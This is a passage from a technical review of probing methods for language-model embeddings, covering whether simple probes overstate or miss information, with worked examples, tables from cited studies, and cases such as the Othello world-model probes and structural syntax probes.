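A linear map can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invent a rule for English in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another for number, −0.5 for both. The model writes a plural verb when the number coordinate is above zero and ignores gender. A rotation can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between these two. Copying the diagonal value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both original coordinates. The number coordinate becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are", as the invented rule predicts.

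The map connects a direction that separates the inputs to another that controls the output, although the model itself never connects them. As a result, the swap makes the model seem to choose the verb by gender. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can create this connection whenever there are two such directions and the inputs are far enough apart. In experiments with Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates was enough to make the model seem to follow the false rule.

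The researchers found a more worrying example in arithmetic, where the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B can add 27 and 64, which requires carrying a one from the units to the tens. With the same kind of map, swapping in a value from a sum without a carry tended to change the answer from 91 to 81, as if the map had found the model's carry variable. But when the researchers deleted the two directions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This suggests that the model did not depend on those directions. It doesn't prove that the model has no carry variable, because *Refit the Probe* shows that such a small deletion can leave the information elsewhere.

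Sutter and colleagues also compared the false gender rule with real number agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions of the embedding space that produce singular and plural verbs. Masculine and feminine subjects were clearly separated, but both lay in the singular region until the researchers intervened. Limiting the map's expressive power is necessary to rule out the trivial solutions of the 2025 theorem, but even a narrow family of linear maps contains connections that the model never makes. To exclude those, researchers have to check that the difference they exploit already affects the model's output without intervention.

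## Can a simple probe still do the work itself?

A high edge-probing score is usually taken to show that the encoder has done the analysis, because a shallow classifier is assumed to be too simple to work out a label from a bare record of the surrounding words. That assumption may be wrong. The classifier might compute the label from traces of neighbouring words, or from an input that even an untrained network arranges in a form it can easily use. Even without a hidden layer, it might have thousands of weights that it can use to memorise. The test data might also be much easier than the task they are supposed to represent.

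### Neighbouring words in a single embedding

Suppose that each embedding records only the word itself and the word before it. A linear probe scores each tag by adding one contribution from the word and another from its predecessor. In one such probe, "blind" adds 1 point to "adjective", a preceding "is" adds 2 points to "adjective", and a preceding "can" adds 2 points to "verb". For "blind" in "love is blind", the adjective tag gets 3 points and the verb tag gets none. In "greed can blind love", the adjective tag gets 1 point and the verb tag gets 2. The probe tags both uses of "blind" correctly, although the encoder has only copied one word into the next word's vector. A linear probe failed on the copying encoder described earlier because that encoder stored words by their position in the sentence. It works here because the words are stored by their position relative to the tagged word.

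Real encoders store roughly this kind of information. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes with 64 hidden units to predict a word's neighbours from that word's embedding alone, choosing among 8,282 words. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
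| The word itself | 84.8 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these estimates conservative. A probe gets no credit for predicting the wrong form of a neighbouring verb, even though for many tasks that form would be almost as useful as the right one. The probes also had only 43,124 training examples, about five for each possible answer.

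From these results they propose the *context-only hypothesis*, that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in embeddings should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual comparisons can't rule it out. A lexical baseline has no access to the neighbours, and a control task tests memory for single words. An untrained encoder does mix in context, but the trained one may just preserve more of it, or preserve it in a form that is easier to use. Making the probe weaker doesn't rule out the hypothesis either, because no theory says which classifier, or how few examples, would be too weak to learn a given task. In their experiments, the most restricted probes often did no better with contextual embeddings than with plain word vectors.

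The idea that a simple probe does the work itself is more plausible for some tasks than for others. A word's tag depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, and a probe can often recover these from the word's embedding. The probe correctly identifies a word three positions away about one time in seven, so it would be hard for it to compute a label that depends on the exact identity of a distant word.

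But embeddings also carry properties of more distant words. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and probed each word's embedding for facts about the other words, including whether the subject was singular, masculine or animate. Probes on fixed word vectors performed at chance except on the word the fact was about, so any success on other words had to come from context. In GPT, an early left-to-right model, probes predicted the subject's number, gender and animacy nearly perfectly from almost every embedding from the subject onwards. In BERT, they also predicted number and animacy well, but on words other than the subject they were right about gender only about 75 percent of the time. Adding clauses and adjectives to the sentences changed little. The probes were MLPs of three sizes, the smallest with three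 layers of 20 units, and all three gave similar results.

When Klafka and Ettinger trained probes to pick the subject from 30 candidate words, accuracy was far above chance but far below 100 percent. They infer that encoders store general features of nearby words more robustly than the words' identities. The comparison is loose, because the feature tasks had only two possible answers and were therefore easier than choosing among 30. Still, a probe may need only the features. If the embedding of "blind" records that the preceding word is a modal verb, the encoder has done part of the work by analysing "can", and the probe does the rest by working out the tag of "blind".

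*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes another way this can happen, which requires only a linear probe. An encoder that learns to predict words produces embeddings that indicate which words would fit a position, such as place names after "traveled to". The total probability of the words that usually belong to a class measures the evidence for that class, and the logarithm of this total is approximately linear in the embedding. A linear probe can therefore label "Jordan" as a location from its context. The encoder does much of the computation by predicting which words fit, but the grouping of words into locations and other classes can come from the probe's training labels.

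### What untrained networks already provide

An encoder with random weights has learned nothing about language, so whatever a probe achieves with it must come from the input, the network's architecture and the probe's own training. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared an untrained recurrent network with trained ones of similar design. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted part-of-speech tags and combinatory categorial grammar supertags, a much finer set of 1,327 labels that specify how each word can combine with the words around it. The table compares the untrained network's first layer with the best layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, and with a lookup table that returns each word's most common label.

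| Task and share of probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network provides more than half of the language model's gain over the lookup table on tags, and nearly two thirds on supertags. With 1 percent of the data, it does worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name words a fixed number of steps away. The probes did this better with the untrained network than with any trained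 one. Since probes on the trained language models still predicted tags more accurately, Zhang and Bowman conclude that these probes must be using more than word identity.

This is good evidence against the strict form of the context-only hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained network might compress the context better. For instance, it could encode "is" and "was" similarly, which would make the exact word harder to recover but the tag easier to learn from few examples. But treating "is" and "was" alike is already a step towards parts of speech, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much analysis counts as structure.

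Zhang and Bowman also trained a real version of the copying encoder, an autoencoder that learns to reproduce its input sentence. The versions without attention, which must compress the whole sentence into a fixed-size summary, reproduced their input almost perfectly. Yet probes on their second layer labelled only 70 to 80 percent of parts of speech correctly, well below the lookup table's accuracy.

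Tenney and colleagues included a similar baseline in the original edge-probing study. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced every weight above them with untrained, random orthonormal matrices, which only mix the coordinates. This encoder beat the word vectors alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of full ELMo's improvement over the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's results with an untrained network and Voita and Titov's codelengths also suggest that random layers supply some useful context and trained layers supply more.

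Their convolutional baselines are a bigger problem for the weak-probe argument, because they have no contextual encoder and the probe must do all the contextual analysis itself. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe fixed word vectors and replaced its first projection with a convolution, a learned filter that also takes in the words on either side. A small window was usually enough to close most of the gap between the word vectors and full ELMo. With one neighbour on each side, the probe closed 72 percent of the gap, averaged over the tasks. With two, it closed 79 percent, and it matched ELMo on constituents.

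The ordinary edge probe may not work the same way, since it receives only what the encoder has left inside the span, while the convolution reads its neighbours' complete vectors. The 79 percent is also compatible with the 70 percent credited to ELMo's learned weights, because ELMo may have learned a great deal that a probe with a small window could also have learned.

ELMo's advantage is clearest over longer distances. When Tenney and colleagues grouped dependency relations by the distance between the two words, full ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight tokens between them than for adjacent words. The scores of the convolutional probes and the random encoder fell rapidly with distance. The gap between the convolutional probes and full ELMo was also larger on coreference, non-core semantic roles and proto-roles.

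Probes can also do surprisingly well on large transformers that haven't been trained. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed linear probes through the training of Pythia-6.9B. One task uses prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and the probe must classify the recipient as the first or the second name. Across 2,000 prompts, a logistic probe was right 92.8 percent of the time before the model was trained. The two prompts for each pair of names contain the same words in a different order, so the random network's embeddings must preserve some information about word order.

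The next table gives results for a wider set of tasks, using a slightly different linear probe. The last column shows how often the fully trained model preferred the correct answer to a single wrong one.

| Task | Probe, before training | Probe, after training | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number, simple | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subject's number, past another noun | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
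| Recipient's name | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which number is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which number is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| True or false: x is greater than y | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The number tasks show how a linear probe can supply an answer that the model barely has. For "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe predicts whether the larger number comes first. If the embedding records both numbers and their order, the probe can compute

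score = v(first number) − v(second number)

where v is a value that it has learned for each number. The numbers run from 2 to 99 and form 1,000 pairs, so each appears in about 20 pairs, enough to learn a rough value from the labels. He and colleagues kept both orders of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, but individual numbers still occurred on both sides. They accept that these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

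A network may have learned something in training even when the untrained baseline is strong. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network that constructs molecules step by step. Linear probes predicted physical and chemical properties from its embeddings of 32,054 molecules, but they did almost as well on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could synthesise, so it had learned something that these probes weren't sensitive to.

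### Shallow does not mean weak in high dimensions

A linear probe's capacity grows with the number of coordinates it reads, though researchers often call such probes weak because they have no hidden layer. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a linear classifier can divide a set of points into two groups. With d coordinates and a bias (a constant term), it can fit every two-way labelling of d + 1 points in general position. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on a line. A straight line can separate three such points in any way, but it can't do the same for four. Of the 16 ways to label the corners of a square, a line can produce 14. The exceptions are the "exactly one of a and b" labelling and its opposite.

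The reason is a matter of counting equations. Write each label yᵢ as +1 or −1 and ask for weights w and a bias b such that

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

This gives one equation per example and d + 1 unknowns. If there are at most d + 1 examples and they are in general position, the equations are independent, so they have a solution.

Pythia-6.9B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe has 4,097 unknowns. Training it on 1,000 examples gives only 1,000 equations, so it can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings perfectly. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence about the embeddings. The probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples, and Cover's count implies that it could still fit exactly half of all labellings of 8,194.

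Testing on new examples partly solves this problem because, as with shuffled labels, answers memorised for individual examples don't help there. He et al. replaced the embeddings for 320 subject–verb agreement prompts with random numbers of the same shape, 4,096 per prompt. The probe had far more coordinates than examples and could fit its training set, but it stayed near chance on prompts it hadn't seen.

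Held-out testing can't rule out memorisation when the test examples reuse items from the training data. If 4,097 words each have one fixed vector, and these vectors are in general position, a linear probe could learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for every word and still answer correctly in new sentences made of the same words. The linear probes in Hewitt and Liang's control task benefited from this, as did the probes that could learn a value for each number. Splitting the data by whatever the probe could memorise, such as words, names or numbers, avoids the problem by ensuring that none of them occurs in both training and test data.

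Even that split leaves the probe free to learn a general rule, such as that a word after "can" is usually a verb.

With a small dataset, reporting only the best layer's score can also make a probe look better than chance. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 800 of the 1,000 examples and tests it on the other 200. If there are two equally common labels and the embeddings contain no information about them, the probe's accuracy will average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best, the expected score rises to about 57 percent if the layers' errors are independent, and somewhat less if they are correlated. Choosing the layer on a separate set of examples avoids this.

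### Shortcuts in the test data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, searched 17 edge probing datasets for answers that a probe could memorise. They measured how often a test item had appeared in the training data with only one label. They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had all its weights random. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy. The scores before filtering are calculated from the percentage drops reported in the paper.

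| Dataset | Items a probe could memorise (%) | BERT, before and after | Random BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 96.5 → 81.6 | 62.1 → 17.4 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 92.9 → 88.0 | 50.7 → 35.8 |
| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 45.0 | 71.7 → 62.2 | 46.2 → 38.2 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 73.3 → 67.8 | 51.0 → 44.5 |
| Dependency edges (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 68.9 → 64.5 | 66.3 → 63.1 |
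| Relations (SemEval) | 3.4 | 56.2 → 55.1 | 22.6 → 22.4 |

Both the trained and the random encoder lost accuracy on parts of speech, but the random one lost nearly three quarters of its score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random encoders rely heavily on memorised answers, and that probes on trained encoders do so much less. They largely attribute the similar scores of trained and random encoders in earlier work to repetition in the data, and argue that codelengths are unnecessary when ordinary probes are used on cleaner data.

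The results support the narrower conclusion that removing repeated items widened the gap between the trained BERT and the random one but didn't create it. The trained BERT was already 34 points ahead on parts of speech before any filtering. One likely reason is that the random BERT, like the random GPT-2 described earlier, had no trained word vectors.

The memorisable share for parts of speech is also hard to reconcile with other work. Ray Choudhury and Kalra put it at 97.1 percent on the Penn Treebank. If that many test words had only the correct tag in training, a lookup table should score at least as high, but Zhang and Bowman's table scored 89.9 percent on that corpus. The share may instead include every word that appeared in training with the correct tag, even if it also appeared with others. In that case, the filtered set would consist of new words and familiar words with unfamiliar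 tags. A probe that memorised tags would get all the familiar words wrong, so the test itself would cause part of the random encoder's collapse. The trained encoder's 81.6 percent is still impressive, since memorised tags could contribute little to it.

Dependency edges are an exception, with the trained and random encoders scoring almost the same both before and after filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's linear probe reads the average of the two words' embeddings, so it can add up evidence from each word but can't compare them. An MLP probe showed a clearer difference, with filtered scores of 86.7 percent for BERT and 80.1 percent for the random copy, but that baseline is still high. Uneven labels can also provide a shortcut. In the coreference dataset, 78 percent of the test pairs don't refer to the same thing, so a probe can get 78 percent of the pairs right by always predicting "no".

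### Controls that would separate these explanations

To find out whether an embedding adds anything to its neighbours' identities, researchers can extend conditional probing from one word to a window. Let W be the context-free vectors of the word and, say, three neighbours on each side. The comparison is then

score([W; R]) − score([W; 0])

where R is the embedding and both probes belong to the same family. A gain of zero would mean that the embedding gives such a probe nothing that the nearby words don't. A positive gain would show that the encoder has contributed distant information or has combined the words in a way that the probe couldn't.

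Using an untrained copy of the encoder as a baseline takes more care than it usually gets. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that three of six models of brain recordings classified sleep stages at least as well with random weights as with trained ones. Two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a single copy can make training look useful or useless by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 random copies of BERT, with the trained word vectors left in place. On a test of spatial information, the random layers made the information in those vectors harder to read, while the trained layers beat the random baseline, slightly at first and eventually by a wide margin. When random layers make information harder to read, a trained encoder can beat them just by leaving its input intact, so the comparison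 should also include the word vectors themselves.

A probe that may rely on shortcuts should be compared with a baseline that exploits them as well as possible. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. The second is more demanding, because the probe would get credit for any surface differences that a weak classifier missed.

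He and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement combines several of these controls. For a prompt such as "The judge by the street", the probe predicts from the last word's embedding whether the *subject* is singular or plural. The subject and the later noun differ in number in 966 of the 2,000 prompts, so a probe that relied on the nearer noun would score only 52 percent. The data split keeps all prompts with the same subject noun together, so memorising subjects doesn't help either. The probe scored 0.43 on the untrained model, 0.95 after 512 training steps and 1.00 at the end of training. The model must therefore have learned something that the probe could not have supplied from the nearest noun or from memory.

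It is still unclear whether the word vectors or the layers above them account for the result. Before training, Pythia's word vectors are random, as are its layers. Training may have made the vectors differ between singular and plural nouns, while the layers only carry that difference to the end of the phrase. Testing a copy with trained word vectors and random layers would show how much of the difference untrained layers carry.

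## Can a simple probe miss information that is there?

A linear probe may fail because the property is missing from the embedding, because it is present in a form that weighted sums can't recover, or because it is in the embedding of a token that the probe never receives. Edge probing freezes the encoder, and Tenney and colleagues noted in 2019 that some information might be hard to reach without training the encoder further.

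### An exclusive-or in two coordinates

In the earlier example, the label was the exclusive-or of coordinates a and b, so it was "yes" when exactly one of them was 1. A linear probe can't read that label. Suppose a records whether a sentence is a question and b records whether it contains "not", with all four combinations equally common.

Whether the embedding "encodes" the exclusive-or depends on the definition:

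| Definition | Is the exclusive-or encoded? |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes, completely (1 bit) |
| Information usable by a linear probe | No (0 bits) |
| Information usable by a probe with two hidden units | Yes, completely (1 bit) |
| Short codelength | Yes, at a small price |
| Information available to the next component | Not to a linear output layer, but yes to an MLP layer |

An embedding with 1,000 coordinates has 499,500 pairs of coordinates, and there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for each pair, so a code designed for such rules needs about 23 bits to specify the right one. Sending 10,000 labels without a probe would take 10,000 bits. A real MLP would need more than 23 bits, because it has to find the pair by training. Hewitt and Liang's criterion also allows this probe, because two hidden units are too few to memorise random labels for a large vocabulary.

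Supporters of linear probes could reply that the probe should fail here, because the encoder stored a and b but did not combine them. This reply assumes that a and b are the basic properties. But if y is the exclusive-or of a and b, then b is also the exclusive-or of a and y. We could equally say that the encoder stores a directly and stores y in a form that is reversed whenever the sentence is a question. The embedding is the same under both descriptions, so to choose between them, researchers have to find out whether the rest of the model uses b or y.

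### The board inside an Othello model

A network trained on the board game Othello provided a real case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The network never received a picture of the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before.

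Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows accuracy at the best layer, in percent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| MLP | 74.6 | 98.3 |

A linear probe can score this well while learning little about colour. About 53 percent of the squares were empty, and whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

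In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, rather than black or white. A linear probe then reached 99.6 percent accuracy. With the old labels, the best linear probe in their comparison reached 75.0 percent and the best MLP reached 98.7 percent.

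The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m and t in separate coordinates, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them. A black disc has m = 1 on one turn and m = −1 on the next, so a single set of weights that works for both can't rely on m.

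Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes neurons that responded to a pattern of colours on odd moves and to its reverse on even moves. Linear probes for black and white became nearly perfect when he trained them on only odd or only even moves. He suspects that the earlier MLP probe had extracted m and t and combined them itself. Before these results, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected a truly non-linear one.

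Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what their probe found. In 1,000 game positions, they altered the activations to change the state of one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the network made 2.72 errors per position. Changing a disc's colour through the MLP probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" reduced it to 0.10. The network therefore does track the board, as the MLP probe had indicated. The linear probe for black and white had missed this information, and trusting that failure led to the mistake about the representation's form.

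Nanda and colleagues' probe on a random network scored at most 37 percent, well below the 61.8 percent from always choosing the most common state for each square at each turn, so Li and colleagues' random-network scores of 73 to 75 percent are a safer comparison. Late in the game, the network often settles on legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probe reads the whole board correctly, so it may sometimes use shortcuts. But the main result has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found accuracies from 90.8 to 99.5 percent across the layers with the new labels, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models they trained on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

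### Labels can hide or supply the structure

In the Othello case, the choice of labels matters as much as the choice of probe. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person looking at the board, but the rules treat the players symmetrically. A network that predicts moves for both can use the same computation on every turn if it represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

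They give another example with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a neuron in a physics model holds the squared distance. Researchers will find a linear representation if they probe for squared distance, but a non-linear one if they probe for distance. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the chosen label as well as the embedding.

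But redefining the labels can also do some of the computation that the probe would otherwise have to do. To label a disc "mine", the researcher has to combine the disc's colour with whose turn it is, which is the same exclusive-or that the linear probe couldn't compute. Researchers could make a linear probe succeed on almost anything if they were free enough to redefine the labels. The new labels are convincing here because the definition is simple, it applies to every square, and the interventions worked. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is independent evidence that the network separates the two players' moves in this way.

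### A curved distance for syntax trees

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, argue that multilingual BERT stores some of its syntax non-linearly. They started with the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a table of weights B so that the distance between two words' embeddings,

d = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖,

matches the number of steps between the words in the dependency tree. In "greed can blind love", for example, "greed" and "love" are two steps apart, because both attach to "blind". To draw a tree, an algorithm connects all the words while keeping the total distance as small as possible.

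White and colleagues replaced d with a distance based on a radial basis function (RBF), which has the same number of learned weights:

d′ = √(2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here σ sets how quickly the new distance levels off. The table gives the percentage of tree edges that each probe recovered, ignoring edge direction.

| Language | Linear probe | RBF probe |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
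| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 |

The improvement is statistically significant in all six languages. White and colleagues infer that at least some syntactic information is encoded non-linearly. They also point out that the RBF formula resembles the one for attention weights. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one for BERT.

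The formula suggests a different explanation. If σ is 1, the RBF probe turns distances of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41. The new distance always increases with the old one, so the order of word pairs from closest to farthest stays the same. The tree-drawing algorithm depends only on that order, so with the same B, the two probes draw the same tree. A linear probe could therefore have produced every tree that the RBF probe did.

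The gain must then come from how training chooses B. The RBF distance can't exceed √2, however far apart two words are in the tree, so training can gain little by getting long distances right and concentrates on nearby words, which matter most for finding edges. White and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation. It fits their finding that the RBF probe beat the linear one in only three of the six languages on a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of words.

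The original structural probe missed information because of its training target, not because it was linear. A polynomial version, which can change the order of distances, recovered more edges than the linear probe in English and Tamil but fewer in the other four languages. The advantage of Hewitt and Liang's MLP on dependency edges is better evidence that a more expressive probe can recover more syntactic information, though that result is for ELMo embeddings.

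### Steering towards an answer that a readout can't find

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as countries followed by their capitals. A function vector is the average difference between the model's activations on prompts with such examples and on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activations for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

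*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares this steering with a simple readout, the logit lens, across 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the activations at an earlier layer. It has no weights to train, so it can't learn the task. The readout succeeds if the right answer is among its ten most probable tokens when the model receives no examples or steering.

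With a threshold of 10 percent, steering and the readout both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten others, and only the readout did in three. The most striking gap on capitals was in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering produced the right city 88 percent of the time, but the logit lens had it in its top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time.

MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units found the answer in five of the ten combinations where the logit lens had failed. For the first letter of a word, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, top-ten accuracy rose from 8 percent with the lens to 91 percent with the MLP. A control probe trained on shuffled answers reached 35 percent. The paper counts a probe as successful only if it beats this control by at least five points, which also excluded the misleading colour results described earlier. The paper presents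 the control as a check on memorisation, but like the other shuffled-label controls, it mainly detects whether a probe is guessing common answers.

The first-letter result shows that the readout missed information, but not that the information was non-linear, because the study included no ordinary linear probe. The only method it tested between the logit lens and the MLP was a correction that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately before applying the output layer. The output layer uses the directions that matter for the next token, and a trained linear probe might have found the letter in other directions.

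The paper describes the other five combinations as invisible to every decoder tested. The decoders' failure is weak evidence of hidden information, partly because the MLPs had so little data. The synonym task has only 88 words, and the researcher split the data by word. Many of the correct synonyms in the test set had probably never been labels in training, and a probe with newly initialised output weights could hardly learn to predict them.

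The two success rates also count different things. Steering succeeds if the capital appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens is tested only on the first. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so if steering made Llama produce the capital as its next word, the capital should appear in the lens's top ten there. Even after steering, it was in the top ten at most 7.8 percent of the time at any layer. The model may therefore write a word such as "the" or a line break before the capital, in which case part of the gap arises because the lens is tested only on the first token.

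Steering can also succeed before the answer is present. The paper interprets a function vector as specifying which operation later layers should perform. Steering worked best in early layers, and when the researcher passed the vectors through the output layer, the most probable tokens were mostly nonsense. If a vector at layer 4 specifies the operation of naming the capital, the city's name may not exist in any usable form until much later, in which case a probe at layer 4 is right not to find it.

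### Words outside the span

Edge probing restricts the probe's input as well as its classifier, and a stronger classifier can't recover information that is missing from the input. With a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, the probe misses little because every token's embedding can reflect the whole sentence. It misses more with a left-to-right model, whose embeddings can't reflect later words.

For example, "man" is a noun in "the old man left" but a verb in "the old man the boats", which means old people operate the boats. In a left-to-right model, "man" has the same embedding in both sentences, so any probe that receives only this embedding must get one of them wrong. The model may work out the right analysis when it reaches "the boats", but it can't then change the embedding of "man".

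Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured this effect with the five-word sentences that Klafka and Ettinger had used. They trained MLP probes on last-layer embeddings from BERT and two Llama models to predict properties such as whether the subject or object is animate. The probes did well on BERT embeddings from every word in the sentence, but very poorly on Llama embeddings from words that came before the one whose property they were predicting.

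Further training that let Llama read in both directions gave it a pattern more like BERT's, but made information about earlier words harder to recover. Adding contrastive training, which trains a model to give matching texts similar vectors, largely reversed that loss. The original Llama models, which read only left to right, still predicted people's ratings of how concrete a word is in its context about as well as BERT did, so these probes seem to have needed little information from the words that followed.

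A left-to-right model also has to collect information about a whole phrase or sentence at some later token. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that this token can be a comma or period. The researchers altered a model's activations either at the phrase that expressed a preference or at the periods, and compared how much the output changed. Altering the periods had 29 percent as much effect as altering the phrase when no irrelevant tokens followed the phrase, and 115 percent as much when 22 did.

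Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that the influence of a sentence's period on a model's answers varies between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Dave is nice." They then replaced the activation at the first period with one from a different prompt and checked whether the model answered according to the other prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, it did so about 20 percent of the time at most layers but 60 percent at layer 4. At that layer, replacing the words of the sentence became much less effective, which suggests that the sentence's content had moved to the period. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, but in Gemma the period had almost no effect.

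In the last five layers of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues could set everything except the periods and the question mark to zero without much loss of accuracy. The question mark ends the prompt, and the model presumably forms its answer there, which makes the result less surprising. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report that articles and commas also carry a lot of context, and that deleting such tokens lowers scores on two benchmarks. But deleting them also makes the text less natural, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from missing context.

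These differences can bias comparisons between models. If two models analyse sentences equally well, but one records each word's role at the word itself and the other at the final period, a probe restricted to the word's span will find the role only in the first. In the original edge-probing study, the base version of BERT beat GPT, a left-to-right transformer of similar size, by about two F1 points on average. Some of that gap may reflect where GPT could store information rather than how well it analysed the sentence. The two models also differed in their training data and objectives. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of bidirectional and left-to-right models with the same data, architecture and training recipe. These pairs allow fairer comparisons, but a span-restricted probe would still favour the bidirectional model in each pair.

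The way a probe represents a phrase can make the bias worse. With a left-to-right model, a probe that reads only the first token of "strawberry ice cream" gets no information about "ice cream", while the last token's embedding can reflect the whole phrase. Word order also matters in languages such as Turkish, where the verb usually comes last. When it does, a left-to-right model's embeddings of the subject and object can't include information about the verb.

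One workaround, described by Feng and colleagues, is to give the model the same text twice and read the embeddings from the second copy. In "the old man the boats. The old man the boats", the second "man" comes after a complete copy of the sentence, so a probe could recover the right tag from its embedding. But repetition changes the model's input, so success shows what the model can compute from repeated text, not what it stores on a normal reading.

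### Telling absence from an unexpected form or place

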